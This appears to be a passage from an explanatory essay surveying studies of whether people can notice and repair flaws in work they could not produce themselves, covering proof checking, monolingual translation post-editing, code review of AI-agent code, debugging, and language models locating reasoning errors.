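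That is weaker evidence than it may seem. All of the reviewers were experienced, so the study doesn't show how they would compare with people who know nothing about the field. Height may be a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, but this doesn't mean that short people would do just as well. The study also used an editor's opinion of each review rather than a count of the errors found, and an editor who hasn't noticed an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it.

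### Judging whether an argument is a proof

Mathematics is a better test because researchers can give the same short arguments to beginners and professionals, and can ask people to prove a theorem before showing them other people's attempts.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) studied eight undergraduates who were taking a course on how to write proofs. Each student first tried to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3, and two succeeded. All eight then judged four attempted proofs of the same theorem that other students had handed in for a take-home test.

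Argument (d), one of the four, proves the converse of the theorem. Apart from its first sentence and a slip in notation, it runs roughly as follows. Let n = 3m. Then n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), so n² is divisible by 3. Each step is correct, but the argument assumes that n is divisible by 3, which is what it was supposed to prove. It shows only that if n is divisible by 3, then so is n².

The students gave a first verdict on each argument and could revise it as they reread. At first they could also say they were unsure, but their final verdicts had to be yes or no.

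| Argument | Is it a proof? | Students right at first | Students right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | No | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| (b) | Yes | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| (c) | No | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| (d) | No | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Selden and Selden report that only 46% of the first verdicts were correct, and say that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. This comparison is a little harsh, because it counts "unsure" as a failure. When students gave a definite first verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23.

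The students' detection rate for the three flawed arguments rose from 42% to 75%, and by the end nobody called the correct one flawed. The interviewer, who also taught their course, helped by answering questions and encouraging them to keep thinking, but she never told them whether an argument was a proof. With only eight students, the percentages are also imprecise.

Only two students had found a proof of the theorem themselves, so at least five of the seven who ended up rejecting argument (d) had been unable to prove it. The two who had found a proof were also the only ones who correctly stated that (d) proved the converse. In Hayes and Flower's terms, most of the others detected the problem without fully diagnosing it.

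One student, identified as KC, came close to diagnosing the error. She read the argument aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions from the interviewer and 30 seconds of silent concentration, she changed her mind. She then noticed that the argument started from n = 3m when it should have started from n² = 3m. KC could locate the flaw, but correcting that line doesn't repair the proof. The remaining steps don't lead from the correct starting point to the conclusion, so somebody has to find a new proof.

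The students were better at spotting small slips. Five of them commented on faulty notation in argument (a), such as n² = 9n², but few comments were about the structure of an argument. Some students thought errors were important even when they were in parts of the argument that didn't affect its correctness. One of the two who had proved the theorem was misled by a false start she had made on her own proof, because she wrongly thought she saw the same misstep in argument (a).

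Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. Three of the six arguments had clear mistakes. The mathematicians reliably rejected these three, but the undergraduates did not.

The mathematicians achieved this even though the groups did not differ significantly in total reading time. The undergraduates spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more of theirs on the words in between. Those words contain most of the logic, such as what the argument assumes and what follows from what. The mathematicians also moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from the one before.

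All of this fits the idea that people who are better at producing proofs are also better at noticing when one fails, but it doesn't show that the first ability causes the second. Mathematicians have also spent years reading other people's proofs, and that practice might be what helps them notice errors.

### When experts disagree about what counts as a flaw

The mathematicians disagreed on the other three arguments, splitting six to six on one. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, had already seen signs of this disagreement among eight mathematicians. All eight agreed on only two of Selden and Selden's four arguments; one dissented on another, and two on the last. The students' detection rate therefore depends partly on accepting Selden and Selden's own verdicts.

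Some of the mathematicians may have missed a flaw that others saw, but their comments suggest that they also had different standards. One called the argument that split the group "probably valid" but said it had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". He had noticed the gap and was unsure whether an author may leave such a gap for the reader to fill.

Larger studies also found disagreement, at least about some arguments. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Weber and Czocher (*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, 2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed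 about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods.

The supposed author of a proof also affects how people judge it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated arguments that the researchers attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the attribution. This is partly reasonable, because a gap that an expert could easily fill may be a sign of confusion in a student. An overseer who checks a machine's draft has to decide whether it is more like an expert's or a student's.

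### Missing flaws because they are rare

Most of these studies gave people work with many errors. Each BMJ paper had 14 planted errors, and three of Selden and Selden's four arguments were wrong. An overseer who checks mostly good work faces a different problem, which psychologists discovered by studying how people search images.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This increase in misses is called the *prevalence effect*. People who rarely find a target learn to give up sooner and become more reluctant to say they have seen one.

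Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 drafts and behaves like the people in this experiment. She misses 35 flawed drafts if 500 are flawed, and 3 if only 10 are. If she had still missed only 7% of the flawed drafts, as in the first case, she would have missed fewer than one of the 10. Better drafts therefore improve the final result by less than one would expect, which matters if stronger AI systems make errors less often.

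Reading a proof is quite unlike searching a picture for a hammer, so the effect might not carry over. Some evidence suggests that it does for simpler documents. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people do clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. However, each person in that group received only about three attacks, and recognising a malicious email takes much less reasoning than following an argument.

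In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the effect by interrupting the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer. An overseer could similarly check a batch of drafts with planted flaws from time to time and then find out which flaws she had missed. The planted flaws would have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult if the real ones are of a kind that nobody has noticed yet.

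## Correcting translations without knowing the source language

Unlike most of those reviewers and mathematicians, an English speaker who knows no Arabic cannot do the work herself, however long she spends on it. But if a machine translates an Arabic news story badly, she may still be able to correct the translation. Researchers call this *monolingual post-editing*. It is the cleanest test available of whether people can correct work they cannot perform, because without the machine's draft they would get nothing right.

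### Ten students and eight news stories

In *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, Koehn (2010) recruited ten students at the University of Edinburgh who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese. Each student worked on the same eight short news stories, four in each language. For half of the stories, they had only the original text and a machine translation to edit. For the other half, they also saw alternative translations of each phrase, and the software suggested ways to complete the sentence they were typing.

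Judges compared every sentence with a version from a professional translation agency. They counted a sentence as correct only if it was fluent English and meant the same thing in the context of the story. They judged three other professional translations of each story the same way.

| Sentences judged correct | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Students, average | 35% | 28% |
| Best student | 50% | 50% |
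| Weakest student | 23% | 12% |
| Professionals, average | 61% | 66% |

The professionals' scores are low partly because the judges were severe. One professional translated a headline about heavy rains that left 43 people dead in India, and all three judges who saw the translation rejected it. Koehn could not tell why. But the professionals also made real mistakes, and one of them reported 243 centimetres of rain in Mumbai over two days instead of 243 millimetres.

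On the Arabic stories, three of the students did about as well as the weakest professional, though the margin of error on each person's score is around ten percentage points. Results varied greatly between stories. When the students had only the machine's draft, they got 45% of the sentences right in a story about Iraqi forces, close to the professionals' 50%. In a story about a suspicious car and several arrests in Britain, they got 10% right, compared with 60% for the professionals.

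A sentence from a Chinese story about Keller, a veteran American goalkeeper who was thinking of retiring, shows what a well-informed editor can do. In the original, the next match, against Colombia, will probably be the last appearance in the tournament for both Keller and the US team. The machine translation was badly garbled and ended with "the united states and kai in the americas cup final performance".

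One student took this to mean that Colombia and the United States would probably both reach the final. Another, who had the best results overall, wrote that the match against Colombia was likely to be the last for the United States and Keller. This student had to work out that "kai" was the goalkeeper, that Colombia was the opponent, and that "final performance" meant a last appearance.

Koehn credits the editors' knowledge of the world and of the subject for successes like this, but the extra help may have mattered too. On this sports story, students got 36% of the sentences right when they could see alternative translations, compared with 12% otherwise. Koehn does not report which kind of help the successful student had.

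Some errors were impossible for any of the students to correct. The machine turned the name Johndroe into "Strong zhuo", and students wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo", because nothing in the draft indicated the real name. Other sentences were so muddled that Koehn thought the students had no chance of correcting them.

The students also did worse on long sentences when they had only the draft. They got 56% of the Arabic sentences with up to 15 words right, but only 27% of those with more than 30. For Chinese, the figures were 48% and 17%. The professionals' scores did not decline steadily with length. The students' decline fits the idea that repair is less likely to succeed the further a draft is from a correct solution, because a long sentence can contain more errors and a student had to repair all of them to get credit.

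Koehn did not have the judges score the unedited machine translations. Some sentences may have been correct before students edited them, so the share that students corrected could be well below the 35% that ended up correct.

### An expert who knew no French

If subject knowledge helps this much, an expert should do better than a student. *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (Schwartz, 2014) tested this with a French scientific article about machine translation of literature. The editor was an English speaker who knew the field but had no training or experience in French.

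The expert saw three machine translations of each of the article's 241 segments, most of which were sentences, and wrote an English version using any parts of them. The expert also rated their confidence in each segment. A bilingual editor dealt with the 32 segments the expert doubted. The expert was confident of the other 209, and a judge fluent in French found that 202 of them conveyed the full meaning of the original.

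Schwartz calls this *triage* because the expert handles most of the text and hands off only the hard parts. This is safe only if the expert's confidence is justified, and here it nearly always was.

The result comes from one editor and one article, and nobody judged how much of the meaning the unedited translations already conveyed. Some indirect evidence suggests that the editing was substantial. Even Google Translate's output, the closest of the three to the final text, needed about 35 word changes per 100 words to match it, though some of those changes may have been stylistic.

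A larger study had less impressive results. In *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), eight English speakers edited machine translations of 3,003 sentences of Russian news. A judge compared their work with professional translations and accepted 64% of the edited sentences, with rates for individual editors ranging from 45% to 72%. The judge was one of the eight editors and had the highest score. Bilingual judges later checked that editor's 950 sentences and found that 63% conveyed the full meaning and another 25% most of it.

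The editors got some help from the Russian text even though they couldn't understand it, because lines on the screen linked each Russian word to its English counterpart. If the machine had moved part of a quoted Russian phrase outside the quotation marks, an editor could see this and move it back.

The organisers of the test had professionals translate some English stories into Russian. Several editors said they could tell which stories these were, because they were easier to edit. When the organisers released the list of these stories, Schwartz found that editors had got 71% of the sentences right in texts first written in English and 57% in texts first written in Russian. The English stories may have kept some of their English word order when they were translated into Russian and back. People who need a translation usually have a text first written in the foreign language, so 57% is the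 better guide to how useful these editors would be.

### Fluent translations and faithful ones

A translation is *fluent* if it reads like well-formed text in the reader's language. It is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the original. Translation researchers usually call faithfulness adequacy. Someone who can't read the original can judge fluency directly but has to infer whether the translation is faithful.

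Clumsy language can help someone correct a translation without knowing the source language, because it often appears where the meaning went wrong. *Improving Translation via Targeted Paraphrasing* (Resnik, Buzek and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an English report that two candidates were in "a virtual tie". In the machine's French translation, they were locked in a virtual necktie. A French speaker who knows no English can tell that this is wrong, but may not guess that the English word "tie" can mean both a necktie and an equal result.

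Resnik and colleagues split the work of correcting machine translations from Chinese between two groups, neither of which needed to know both languages. English speakers marked the parts of a translation that looked wrong. Chinese speakers then rephrased the corresponding parts of the original, and the machine translated the rephrased text. One sentence went from "Water play life evolve into important to use" to "Water in the evolution of life played an important role".

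The pilot covered only eleven sentences, but unlike Koehn's and Schwartz's studies, it also scored the machine's first attempts. On a scale of 1 to 5, average fluency rose from 2.4 to 3.3, and the rating for how much of the meaning came across rose from 2.9 to 3.5. So people who could not have translated the sentences improved the translations, although the English speakers only noticed and located errors.

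An editor who doesn't know the source language can catch some errors in a fluent translation, when a sentence contradicts the rest of the story or something she knows. But she has no way to notice a mistranslation that reads fluently and fits its surroundings.

Schwartz's expert was confident of seven segments that were flawed. In one of them, a French sentence meaning that current techniques make it possible to produce translations whose quality keeps rising was translated as "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve", which omits the clause about producing translations. Little was lost in this case, but the expert could not have detected the omission from the English, however carefully they read it. A translated contract could omit a condition and read just as smoothly. The expert could have noticed some of the other flaws from the English alone, such as a reference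 to "the profile of the player" in a passage about readers.

Fluent mistranslations can do serious harm. In 2017, Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them" (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018, *Fluency Over Adequacy*).

Martindale and Carpuat also tested how errors affect trust. They showed 89 people five machine translations, each followed by a human one. Trust in the system fell sharply among people who saw a clumsy translation. It barely changed among those who saw a fluent but misleading one, even after they had seen the human version. The survey didn't measure whether these people understood that the two versions differed in meaning, so they may have missed the error.

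*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translation errors lead people to make wrong decisions. In the experiment, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington read short Spanish messages with English translations, rated the translations, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. One message meaning "I saw a story come to life" was mistranslated as "I saw history come to life". The right picture showed an illuminated open book, and the wrong one showed a screen with a historical speech.

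Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed the translation errors and chose pictures equally well with or without them. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning, and misleading translations made them choose the wrong picture more often. Misleading translations had the same effect on visitors with no Spanish, whose ratings did not show that they had noticed even clumsy sentences such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol".

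That last result is surprising, because English speakers had spotted these errors when the researchers prepared the test. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and each saw one of three types of error, so the study may have missed a moderate effect. The visitors also had less information than Koehn's students, who worked with whole stories and were told to correct them. According to Xiao and colleagues, people who knew no Spanish relied on the translations because they could not assess them, not because they were confident the translations were right.

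### Help for people who can read only one of the languages

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four ways to help people judge translations they couldn't read. Unlike Koehn's students, who could read the translation but not the original, these participants could read only the original. The 72 English speakers whose answers counted knew little or no Spanish. Each was shown 20 Spanish translations of sentences about COVID-19 and decided whether each one was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations unsafe, mostly because of planted errors that changed or left out something important.

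Participants first decided on their own, and then again with one of these kinds of help:

- *Error highlights* marked suspicious words in the Spanish text.
- An *explanation*, written by a language model, assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
- A *back-translation* showed what the Spanish said after Google Translate had turned it back into English.
- A *question table* listed questions about the English text, with one set of answers from the original and another from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue.

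| Kind of help | Unsafe translations sent for review | Safe translations sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 27% |
| Error highlights | 55% | 25% |
| Explanation | 68% | 29% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 20% |
| Question table | 69% | 15% |

Without help, the participants let almost half of the unsafe translations through. They still did better than guessing, since they sent far fewer of the safe ones for review. Perhaps they recognised numbers and Spanish words that resemble English ones.

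People who received the question table had the best results, but they had also done better than the other groups before they saw it. Their overall accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, about the same as with back-translation. Both methods let people compare two English texts and decide for themselves. With the explanations, people caught about as many unsafe translations as with the question table, but they switched from a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 8% for the question table and 7% for back-translation.

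The highlights helped least. Knowing where a flaw is doesn't help much if the person can't read the passage, and one participant complained that the highlights were useless without the meaning of the highlighted words.

All four aids help people notice flaws, but none enables an English speaker to fix the Spanish. Even with the question table, people let 31% of the unsafe translations through.

Back-translation can also mislead people, because the second translation may undo an error in the first. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English, which could happen if a system translated the idiom word for word in both directions. *INVAR-Agri* also describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident but did not improve their translations. But in a study with physicians, back-translation exposed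 a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did.

Koehn's students could not have used back-translation, because it would have produced Arabic or Chinese, which they could not read. An editor in their position could ask for a second English translation from a different system. Schwartz's expert had three translations to compare, and differences between them may have shown which parts to doubt.

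Software can also choose which translations a bilingual expert should check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. In a sample with many risky passages, the researchers ranked the translations by how much the Pali changed when it was translated into English and back. The riskiest fifth contained 139 major errors, compared with 147 when they ranked the translations by a simpler score based partly on how unusual the original passage was.

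### What is left to correct when the English is always fluent

The students in 2010 had plenty of bad English to correct, but machine translation has since improved greatly. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the rankings of professional and machine translations in an annual competition where annotators mark the errors in both. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of the six language pairs in which it was ranked. In 2024, it was ranked in three pairs, and the best machine translation beat it in all three.

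The remaining errors are more often errors of meaning. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used a language model to mark flaws in machine-translated sets of test questions, and found that most concerned accuracy rather than fluency or style. A person who knows only the language of the translation would struggle to find such flaws.

Current systems still make translation errors in simple sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts, images and recordings that leading systems struggle to translate. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

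A Czech reader who knows no English might notice the mistake, because women can't hold the men's record. But she could not tell whether the English text described male nurses or a women's record, so she would not know which to correct. Comparing the three translations would not help her, because they all contain the same mistake.

Zouhar and colleagues attach a rule to each example. In this case, the rule is that the Czech word for "nurse" must not imply that the nurses are women. Someone who could not have translated the sentence can use the rule to check whether a translation gets this point right. However, a person who understands both languages has to write the rule, and it covers only the error that person had in mind. This works for a fixed set of test sentences, but a new document has no such rules.

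Editors who know the subject can still catch claims that are fluent but implausible. One professional translator wrote, in good English, that Mumbai had 243 centimetres of rain in two days. A reader who knows something about the weather would doubt that almost two and a half metres had fallen, and might guess that the unit was wrong. If the translator had written that the floods killed 45 people instead of 43, no English reader could have noticed without another source.

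Better drafts therefore need smaller repairs, but they also lack many of the clues that showed an editor where repairs were needed. None of these newer studies tested whether editing by people who don't know the source language still improves current translations. Such an editor may now be most useful for the triage that Schwartz proposed, in which she passes doubtful sentences to someone who can read the original. But she will pass on only the sentences she doubts, and Schwartz's expert was confident about the one that was missing a clause.

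## From noticing to repairing in code review

Someone who can't read a program's code can still run the program to see whether it does what it should, whereas an English speaker who edits a translation from Arabic has no way to test the result. Engineers test software this way, and often a colleague also reads each change before it goes into a shared product, a practice called *code review*. Researchers can plant a flaw in a program and follow it from the first check to the finished repair to see where people fail to notice or repair it.

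### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks. An AI coding agent wrote the code for each task directly into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

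The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant was due to get correct code twice, code with a *silent defect* twice, and code with a visible failure twice. A silent defect was an error the automatic checks missed. A visible failure made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem.

Participants readily identified the visible failures. Automatic checks did not reveal the silent defects, so people had to find them by reading the code closely, thinking about the requirements or running a better test. Among the 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects that had usable results, participants resolved the defect in 28, or 39%.

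### A refund that the program ignored

One of the tasks asked for a function that works out each member's total charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's faulty version treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
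|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The first test checks the code but not how it handles refunds. The second is better chosen, since it covers one of the special cases in the task, but the defect is in a different one. Only the third exposes it. The person running that test still has to realise that $50 is the wrong answer, get the code changed so that it subtracts refunds, and run the test again to confirm that the total is zero.

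Very little of this requires Python. Anyone who has returned a purchase knows that a full refund should cancel the charge, and could tell the agent to subtract refunds without knowing how to write the code. The task is therefore a good example of work that people could correct but not perform. It was also the easiest of the six tasks, with 9 of 12 participants resolving the defect.

### Where people lost the defects

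Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 6 (8%) |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 25 (38%) |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 (13%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 (14%) |
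| Resolved it | 26 | 4 (13%) |

By far the largest loss came when people had to choose what to check. In 23 attempts, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In two of the 25 attempts in that row, participants resolved the defect without a targeted check. Adding these two to the 26 in the last row gives the total of 28.

If those two also count as noticed, the detection rate was 45% (32 of 71) and the repair rate was 88% (28 of 32). Perfect repair would therefore have raised the share of resolved defects only from 39% to 45%. Choosing better checks could have raised it much more, since 65% of the 40 attempts that included a relevant check ended with the defect resolved. That figure probably overstates the possible gain, because the people who chose relevant checks may have been better programmers or had easier tasks.

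The hardest task shows that people can miss a defect even when the repair is tiny. The function was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but the agent's code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 into a single booking from 9 to 11. Deleting one character would have fixed it, but only 1 of 12 participants resolved the defect. In the dinner-party puzzle, a draft one change away from a solution was easy to repair partly because an unhappy guest always complained. This code was just as close to a solution, but nothing drew attention to the flaw.

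Halfway through the study, after three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checking about as often (92% of attempts before and 91% after), but recognised the defect much more often. One participant said a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

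A visible failure may have made people more alert too, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Two-thirds of the code in this study was faulty, so an overseer whose agent is usually right would have fewer reminders to look closely.

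### Skill and confidence

The rate at which people resolved the silent defects rose with self-described programming skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching the agents' mistakes.

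This link between skill and success suggests that people who cannot perform a task will be worse at overseeing it, but the study did not test such people. The tasks were short, and all participants had to report basic proficiency in Python and complete a simple practice problem without the agent. Many of them could probably have written the code themselves, given more time. The study is therefore better evidence about where checking fails than about how often it would fail for someone who can't program.

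Some participants came closer to that situation. One said they had "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", so they accepted the code and ran the test cases. This can work if the tests cover the right risks. With the refund, understanding the expected output was enough to design a revealing test.

People who missed a defect were usually confident that their solution met all the requirements. After 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated that confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, and less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

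This makes it risky to let overseers decide which drafts need an expert. The editor who corrected a French article without knowing French could do this well, because nearly all the passages the editor felt sure about were right. But if these programmers had sent an expert only the solutions they rated 3 or lower, the expert would have seen 9 of the 43 that were still faulty. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Samuel Kaufman and colleagues, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Assertions are conditions that a program must satisfy, so it seems that people can be overconfident about the checks an AI writes as well as about its code.

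Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they resolved, and one said the opposite. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

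Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into making the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have caught the other defects.

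### What reviewers look for

Code review at large companies seems to have a similar weakness. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. They then sorted 570 comments from the company's reviews by subject. Only 14% were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making the code more readable or removing unused parts. Most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors, and only five were about security.

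We can't calculate a detection rate from these figures because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have written few comments about defects because there were few to find, but the interviews suggest that many reviewers kept to what was easy to see. A senior developer had watched colleagues comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. Much like the participants who reran the supplied example, these colleagues did a real check, but of something less important.

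The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. They said finding defects required more understanding than any of their other goals for a review. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. The main difference was that these reviewers' comments were deeper and more likely to identify subtle problems. An overseer who couldn't have written the code is probably in the same position as a reviewer who doesn't know the files.

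Finding security flaws in code review depends largely on thinking to look for them. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focused on during code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers had brought it up, 111 said they always considered it, though some may have said so because it sounded responsible.

An earlier experiment tested whether a reminder helps people find a real flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. One version inserted text typed by users directly into a database command, so an attacker could add other commands. This kind of attack is famous and described in textbooks. The other let employees buy extra holiday days without checking that the number was positive,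 so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many of those who had missed it now found it, which suggests that they had the knowledge but hadn't thought to use it. But 60 of the 146 participants still couldn't find it. Participants found the famous attack much easier to detect than the negative number, even though people need no security training to ask what happens if someone buys minus five days.

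Reviewers can miss security flaws even when they are asked to look for them from the start. In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to raise more false alarms, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have reflected how readily they reported anything suspicious.

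### Finding the cause of a known bug

In all of these studies, the reviewers first had to notice that something was wrong. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, removed that step. They gave 12 people, 11 of them professional software engineers, 27 real bugs from two widely used programs. For each bug, the participants received a short report of the problem and a test that failed because of it. They had to find the cause, explain it and write a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes the bug.

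One bug was in a program called find, which searches for files. A user who types "-2" after a certain option wants files that are less than two days old, but the program listed files that were exactly two days old. The program processed the "-2" twice. The first time, it moved its place marker past the minus sign and never moved it back. The second time, it therefore read only the "2" and interpreted it as exactly two days. Moving the marker back after the first reading fixes the bug, but someone reading the user's complaint would not learn that a marker was involved.

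By their own estimates, participants spent an average of 32 minutes diagnosing each bug and 16 minutes patching it. A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements in the code, often in several places, while half the patches changed three lines or fewer. Of the four bugs participants found hardest to diagnose, three needed only a one-line fix. One of these was a crash that happened far from the error that caused it.

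For an average bug, ten of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis. Their patches were less reliable. Although 97% passed the test that had failed before, the researchers reviewed them and found only 63% correct. The incorrect patches often broke something else. The 63% is well below the 88% repair rate in *Looks Fine to Me*, where the programs were far smaller. The two programs that Böhme and colleagues used each have more than 17,000 lines of code, so a change can unexpectedly break many more things.

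A trial run with students shows that people may be unable to repair a bug even when someone else has noticed it. Five graduate students who considered themselves advanced or expert programmers in C, the language of these programs, tried the same tasks for a day and submitted five patches in total. A professional dealt with more than one bug an hour on average. Each student had a test to check whether the original problem was gone, but they could not work through somebody else's large program quickly enough to find the cause.

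An overseer who cannot program would presumably do even worse if she had to trace the bug herself. But if the producer is an AI agent, she might only have to give it the failing test, ask for another draft, and judge the result. Judging by the test alone would be risky. By Böhme and colleagues' figures, she would have accepted 97% of the patches, including about a hundred that were wrong.

### Whether people who can repair code can also write it

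Beginners also find bugs harder to locate than to fix. Students at several institutions said so in *Debugging From the Student Perspective*, and tests of student performance suggest the same. In one study, 21 students taking their second programming course found 70% of the bugs in their debugging tasks and fixed 97% of those they found. The bugs were typical of a first course, such as errors in arithmetic or in the condition that ends a loop. A student who notices that a loop runs one time too many has little left to work out.

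The same researchers also had the students write a program. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but the reverse was less reliable, since some good programmers were poor at debugging. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites two studies with this pattern. A repair rate of 97% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many people can correct programs that they couldn't write.

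More of these beginners could write programs but not repair them than could repair programs but not write them, which suggests that repairing isn't simply an easier version of writing. This is probably because finding a bug in somebody else's code requires following a plan the student didn't make, whereas a student who writes her own program can use the methods she knows and avoid the rest.

However, these students were debugging without an AI agent and had to find each bug by understanding the program. Someone who tests the billing function with a refund and tells an agent that the total should be zero has the agent's help and doesn't need to understand the program. The studies show that people who can repair code *by reading it* can usually write it too. They provide much less evidence about people who judge a program by what it does and leave the code to the agent. That group matters more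 for this question, and *Looks Fine to Me* included only a few people who came close to belonging to it.

### Language models that could not find their own mistakes

Language models once had the same trouble locating errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's model PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. The researchers asked five models to identify the first wrong step in each answer, or say there was none. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 53% of the time. People with no special expertise had marked the mistakes in the answers to most of these puzzles, and they agreed almost completely.

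To test correction separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model went back to that point, wrote a different step and continued from there. For comparison, they had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers put right, restarting at the mistake | Wrong answers put right, restarting at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% |
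| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 18% | 5% |

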